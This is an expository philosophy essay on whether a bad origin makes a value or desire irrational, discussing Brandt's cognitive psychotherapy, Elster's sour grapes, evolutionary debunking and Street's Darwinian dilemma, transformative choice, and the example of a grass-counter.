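In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Sennett writes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excludes rewards, evaluative language, the prestige of an adviser and artificial relaxation because he wants only facts and logic to influence the result. A desire is irrational if it would disappear under this procedure, and rational otherwise. The test applies to final ends as well as means.

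Brandt thought that people learn many desires by association and can unlearn them, especially by learning to tell similar things apart. A man who dislikes all dogs because one bit him can remind himself how his neighbour's spaniel differs from that dog. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes four kinds of faulty origin that this reflection might expose:

- A false belief. A man wants to be a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure, but they care more about whether he is happy.
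- Advertising or cultural bias. A woman dislikes a low-prestige job that she has never tried and might enjoy.
- An untypical example, such as the one dog that bit.
- Severe early deprivation. Someone who grew up poor is driven to pile up money.

The would-be stockbroker wants the job only to please his parents, so we can already criticise his desire using ordinary means-end reasoning. Brandt's test adds something only if it can also remove desires that serve no further end.

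Brandt's example of a rich man who dislikes luxury because he was poor as a child shows how hard this is to establish. Brandt was confident that the man could overcome his aversion by firmly telling himself that his situation had changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* reports an objection. If the man avoids luxury because he thinks it will ruin him, correcting that belief will probably remove the aversion, but the aversion was only a means to staying rich. If the aversion has become part of his character, he may know he can afford a better coat and still not want one. It is then unclear whether knowing the facts will remove the aversion, or whether he is irrational if it doesn't.

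Brandt accepted that some desires resist any amount of reflection because people learned them so firmly in childhood, and he counted them as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger to his health would then have a rational desire to overeat. Reflection can even strengthen a desire with a bad origin. Piper points out that a woman who thinks about her early poverty may congratulate herself on her wealth and want more of it.

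The test also goes wrong about desires that are easy to destroy. Hubin imagines wanting tripe for dinner, although repeatedly picturing where tripe comes from would put him off it, perhaps just because he is squeamish. He also imagines someone who wants to spend her life with a man but would stop wanting to, perhaps just out of insecurity, if she knew every thought he had ever had. She will never know all those thoughts, and it is hard to see why the effect they would have on her should count against staying with him.

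Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive exposure to the facts, not whether it *would*. Survival shows that a desire is hard to change, but to show that it has merit, we would have to decide which facts are good reasons for giving it up, and Brandt designed his test to avoid that judgment.

Brandt's defenders can say that information differs from other influences because it tells a person what her desire is really for. But Sennett notes that drugs and conditioning can remove desires too, and asks why only the effects of information should bear on whether a desire is rational. We can answer the parallel question about beliefs, because evidence is part of the normal way of forming them, while a drug that removes a belief disrupts that process. Nobody has shown that desires normally depend on facts in the same way. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the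 same book, Piper suggests that Brandt's distinction is really between psychologically healthy and unhealthy desires.

Brandt did offer reasons to care about passing his test. He thought most of us prefer to have rational desires, and that irrational ones tend to make us worse off. But he admitted that this argument doesn't work on someone who is uninterested in happiness and doesn't mind the discomfort of conflicting attitudes. The requirement to have desires that pass the test is therefore hypothetical.

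Suppose two men took up counting grass out of an early fear of people, as Rawls imagined, and both now value it for its own sake. Vivid reminders that most people are kind would end the first man's interest in counting but not the second's. By Brandt's test, the first man's value is irrational and the second's is rational, although both came from the same fear.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story in the 1980s to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox in the fable has a false belief about how the grapes taste, so Hume could already criticise him. Elster's problem is clearer if we imagine a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped liking sweet things because he can't have any.

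Elster thought this kind of change was suspect because the fox doesn't decide to stop wanting grapes or notice why he has stopped. Elster contrasted it with character planning, in which a person deliberately works on her own desires. A Stoic or a Buddhist, for example, may think she will live better if she wants only what she can have, and may train herself for years until she is as indifferent to grapes as the fox.

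To apply Elster's test, we ask whether a person's desire changed through a hidden process that responded to her limited options or through her own planning. Suppose two runners injure their knees. Within a month, Tomas finds running tedious and vain, and he doesn't realize that his injury has influenced his view. Samira decides that she doesn't want to spend her life longing to run marathons, so she takes up swimming and practises until she loves it. Tomas seems to have deceived himself, whereas Samira's change seems sensible.

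The contrast is less convincing as a general rule, because people often adapt without planning to. A boy who grows up far from the sea may come to love mountains partly because they are nearby, and his love of them can be reasonable even if he never planned it. Bruckner (2009) argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He thinks that whether such a preference is rational depends on how the agent appraises it. Tomas's preference could be rational if he learned what had happened to him and was glad to be free of running, but it would be irrational if he felt that he had fooled himself.

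Bruckner's proposal handles the boy's case well. But it judges a preference by what the person thinks of it now rather than by its origin, and the same limited options may have shaped that opinion too. Suppose a woman grows up where girls can't go to school and comes to want no education. When someone asks whether she approves of this preference, she says that a modest woman should have it. Her approval is little evidence that the preference is rational if both came from the same upbringing.

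We could require her to reflect more carefully, with more information about the lives open to educated women. But if she has to picture those lives fully and vividly, the test becomes much like Brandt's and has the same problem, since a firmly learned attitude may survive any amount of reflection. If she may reflect casually, almost any preference could pass, including a circular one that she is proud of.

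*Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to adaptation. The case of a woman who lost interest in learning after being kept out of school supports this. We might object that she would be better off with an education, or that it was unjust to keep her out of school. Both objections would be just as strong if she had been born with no interest in learning. And if Rawls's grass-counter had lost his other interests because he was incapable of enjoying them, his adaptation would probably strike us as fortunate.

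### Debunking by evolution

A different objection to a value's origin is that whatever produced it would have produced it whether or not the thing was worth valuing. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of such arguments:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. Epistemic premise: that process doesn't track the truth.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

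The simplest example is someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe. If a woman believes a bridge is safe only because her coin came up heads, she is not justified in trusting it once she remembers this.

A strange cause doesn't by itself undermine a belief. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is true, Marx may have given good reasons for his views, and a critic who ignores them confuses causes with reasons. The disease may also have led him to look for evidence, which then sustained his belief. The causal premise requires a process that excludes anything that tracks the truth.

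Beliefs about what is valuable for its own sake are especially vulnerable to debunking because people can seldom support them with anything except intuition. Someone who thinks that pain is bad in itself, for example, can defend that belief only by considering what pain is like. If a debunker discredits the intuition, the belief may have no other support.

Parfit saw this threat but thought it was limited. He granted that evolution probably explains why nearly everyone would rather have pain in the past than in the future. In his view, this stops us from treating the wide agreement as evidence that the preference is justified, but leaves open whether it is. Kahane thinks Parfit concedes too little. If our only ground for thinking the preference justified is that it seems so, and it would have seemed so even if it weren't, we aren't entitled to that belief. This argument still doesn't show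 that the preference is unjustified, since an unsupported belief may be true.

Debunkers also struggle to limit their arguments to the values they want to discredit. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argues that evolution can explain why people favour their families but not why they should care impartially about everyone, so only the impartial view escapes debunking. Kahane replies with his own version of the grass-counter, who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special, and that if he counts any grass he ought to count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting all of it is pointless too. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for a few people, extending that concern to everyone doesn't justify it.

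### Street's Darwinian Dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes an argument of this kind against value realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Parfit's value-based theory is realist in this sense.

She starts from the premise that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that treated the danger of an act as a reason to do it would soon die, while one that felt drawn to protect its young would tend to leave descendants. Selection probably worked on simple, unreflective tendencies like these, which we share with chimpanzees and which then shaped our considered judgments. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, we would presumably have a very different morality.

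A realist has to say how this history relates to the truth about value, and Street argues that both possible answers lead to trouble.

The first option is that there is no relation. Relying on our values would then be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could reply that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street answers that people always assess some of their values by relying on others, so if evolution has distorted them all, the values they use to make corrections are distorted too.

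The second answer is that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Parfit once suggested that natural selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, much as it favoured speed in cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a simpler one of her own. A mother who feels that she should help when her baby cries will tend to do so, and is therefore more likely to leave descendants. This explains her feeling whether or not it reflects an independent truth about value. Street thinks that her hypothesis is also clearer, and that it better explains why people make these judgments and not others.

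David Enoch has offered realists a reply to the evolutionary challenge. He assumes that survival is generally at least somewhat good. If it is, then evolution pushed our ancestors roughly towards the truth by pushing them to value what helped them survive, even though it wasn't tracking the truth. The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a value judgment when all value judgments are in doubt. He can answer that we couldn't defend our eyesight either without relying on something we have seen. That is a fair reply to someone who demands a proof that assumes nothing, but people could defend almost any value in a similar way. For example, someone who values counting blades of grass could assume that counting them is good and conclude that he was lucky to be drawn to it.

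Kahane also questions the causal premise, because values vary so much between cultures and periods that evolution is unlikely to explain them all in a straightforward way. Perhaps we should trust each value less the more evolution influenced it. Even this would be unsettling, because the belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain in evolutionary terms.

However, the argument depends on there being evaluative truths that evolution could have led us to miss. Kahane points out that debunkers usually overlook this assumption, and that someone like Bernard Williams, who rejects independent values, has no reason to be impressed by their arguments. Suppose two fathers learn that evolution explains why they value their children's lives. One thinks he has detected an independent truth, so he has to ask whether he would have believed it even if it were false. The other thinks that his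 children matter to him because he cares about them. He has learned where his caring came from, but he never claimed that it accurately reported an independent truth.

Street welcomes this result. She presents her dilemma as a reason to give up realism, not our values. On her view, creatures began to value things because those that did tended to survive, and value exists only because creatures came to value things. People can still be mistaken about value when a judgment doesn't fit with the rest of what they value, and a man who favours his own ethnic group could be wrong for this reason.

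Someone who shares Street's view can also care about where a value came from if her other values give her reason to. A woman who prizes thinking for herself might discover that she admires a politician only because of clever advertising, and be ashamed of it. Her complaint depends on her prizing independent thought, so a person who didn't mind being led by advertisers would have no such complaint.

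Debunking therefore poses little threat to a grass-counter who is devoted to counting but has no opinion about whether it is worthwhile. It threatens him only if he also believes that counting has independent value. He would then have to explain how he came to recognise this value. Pointing out that natural selection has never favoured counting grass wouldn't help him because, as Kahane notes, a more random process would be even less likely to lead to the truth.

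### Reasons to gain a new value

An agent might also acquire a value for good reasons. Schmidtz's Kate came to love surgery because she already wanted a career. It is harder to see how someone could have a reason to acquire a value that doesn't serve anything she cares about now. If the reason comes from her present values, she is only serving those values, and if it comes from the new value, she can't yet appreciate it.

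L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that people face this problem in some of their most important choices. Suppose that Clara, who has no children and doesn't much want any, is deciding whether to have one. Paul thinks that having a child will teach her what being a parent is like, which she can't learn in advance, and may also change what she cares about most. To calculate the expected utility of having a child, Clara needs to know how good that life would be for her. She can't imagine it well enough to say, and even if she could, she would have to choose between judging it by her present values and by the ones she would acquire.

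Clara could consult surveys of how happy parents are. Paul doesn't think this is enough, because Clara would be letting statistics about other people replace her own view of her future. Paul suggests she instead ask whether she wants to discover what life as a parent, and the new preferences it brings, would be like. Clara can decide that, but curiosity is a value she already has, and it could equally favour any other transformation she can't imagine in advance, including becoming devoted to grass.

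Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), defends a calculation. He thinks that a person should combine the values she has at different times, including past ones, by taking a weighted average. To keep the sums short, leave out Clara's past. Suppose that her present self rates being a parent at 2 and staying childless at 6. If she has a child, she will come to rate being a parent at 9. If she doesn't, she will go on rating her life at 6. Let w be the weight of her present values and 1 − w the weight of her later ones:

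Having a child = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Staying childless = 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

Clara should have a child if w is less than 3/7, or about 0.43. She can therefore have a reason to acquire a value that her present values count against. The calculation assumes that we can measure her present and future values on one scale, which isn't obvious, since she never holds both at once.

The calculation also seems too generous to values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a pill would make Clara love counting grass so much that she would rate a life of it at 10. Her present self rates that life at 0. If w is 0.3, taking the pill scores 7, which is higher than the score for staying as she is. Most people would think that result is wrong. We could give less weight to a future self whose values came from a pill, but that would assume a pill is a bad origin, and we had hoped to use the calculation to work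 out which origins are good.

The two selves may disagree, with no neutral point of view from which to settle the matter. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in her life and good from another, because a transformative experience may leave her better off with that preference than with the alternatives.

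Having a good reason to acquire a value also doesn't guarantee that someone will stand by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself want the useless accessories he has to sell. When he loses his job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them. He remembers why he came to want them and decides not to act on the desire. Millgram concludes that the desire was never quite genuine. The encyclopedia suggests that this might be true of a desire produced by a pill, but that people who improve themselves gradually usually adjust their other attitudes too, so that the new desire fits with them.

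Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about such gradual changes. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake. She dimly senses that music is worth more than she can currently hear in it, and she hopes to see this clearly later, so she isn't working only for the chocolate or a good grade. Callard calls her reason for taking the class proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. The student can act on this reason because she already grasps a little of the value, and she can admit that her present reason is inadequate.

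This is a more believable account of how people come to love music than Paul's or Pettigrew's, since the student doesn't have to choose blindly or weigh her future self's preferences alongside her present ones. It fits Clara less well if having a child would change her all at once. The account also depends on whether music has something worth loving. If it does, the student was right to trust her dim sense of it. If a man feels similarly drawn to counting grass and trains himself to love it, but there is nothing in it to appreciate, he has made a mistake. A neo-Humean would say that both changed their tastes, and would deny that either learned what was worth loving.

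Few people acquire their deepest values in any of these ways. A girl who has loved her brother since she was two never had a reason to start, but nobody would call her love irrational because of this.

### One value, two histories

We can test whether a bad origin is itself a defect by comparing two people who differ only in how they acquired a value. Mara came to love string quartets by growing up with them, while Lena loves them because a hypnotist made her do so without her permission. Years later, both women love quartets for their own sake. They admire the same passages and are bored by the same performances, and either would miss a concert to look after a sick friend.

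If Lena's love of the quartets is irrational and Mara's isn't, the difference must lie entirely in how they acquired it. But their values are equally coherent, and they have the same reasons to go to concerts on both desire-based and value-based theories, since their desires are the same and so are the quartets.

Lena has a complaint against the hypnotist, who had no right to interfere with her mind. Some philosophers think that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values, and on this view Lena may be less autonomous than Mara. Neither point shows that her love is irrational. Similarly, a man whose arithmetic teacher beat him has a complaint against the teacher, but the beatings don't make the arithmetic he learned incorrect.

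The hypnotist would matter more if he had left Lena unable to notice that a performance was dull, because there would be something wrong with how she values music now. Her history would explain the fault, and might lead a friend to look for it, but the fault would be the same if she had been born with it. So a bad origin seems to be evidence of a defect rather than a defect in itself.

It can also be evidence about what is worth valuing. Suppose that there is a truth about whether quartets are worth loving, and that each woman is convinced they are. How far her conviction supports that conclusion depends on a ratio:

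P(conviction, if quartets are worth loving) ÷ P(conviction, if they aren't)

The hypnotist chose quartets at random and would have succeeded with anything, so for Lena the ratio is 1, and her conviction is no evidence. Mara's parents might have stopped playing quartets if they had found nothing in them. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, her ratio is 2, and her conviction doubles the odds that quartets are worth loving. Lena's discovery means that she needs other evidence, such as what Mara and other listeners hear in quartets, but it doesn't count against quartets.

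The same holds for the man who took up counting grass because he was afraid of people. His fear would have driven him to any solitary pursuit, so he can't treat his conviction that counting matters as evidence that it does. A grass-counter with an untroubled childhood is in a better position only if he was attracted by something about the grass that wouldn't have attracted him to a worthless pursuit. If no truth about worth exists apart from what people value, the ratio has nothing to measure, and neither man can learn from his childhood that he values the wrong thing.
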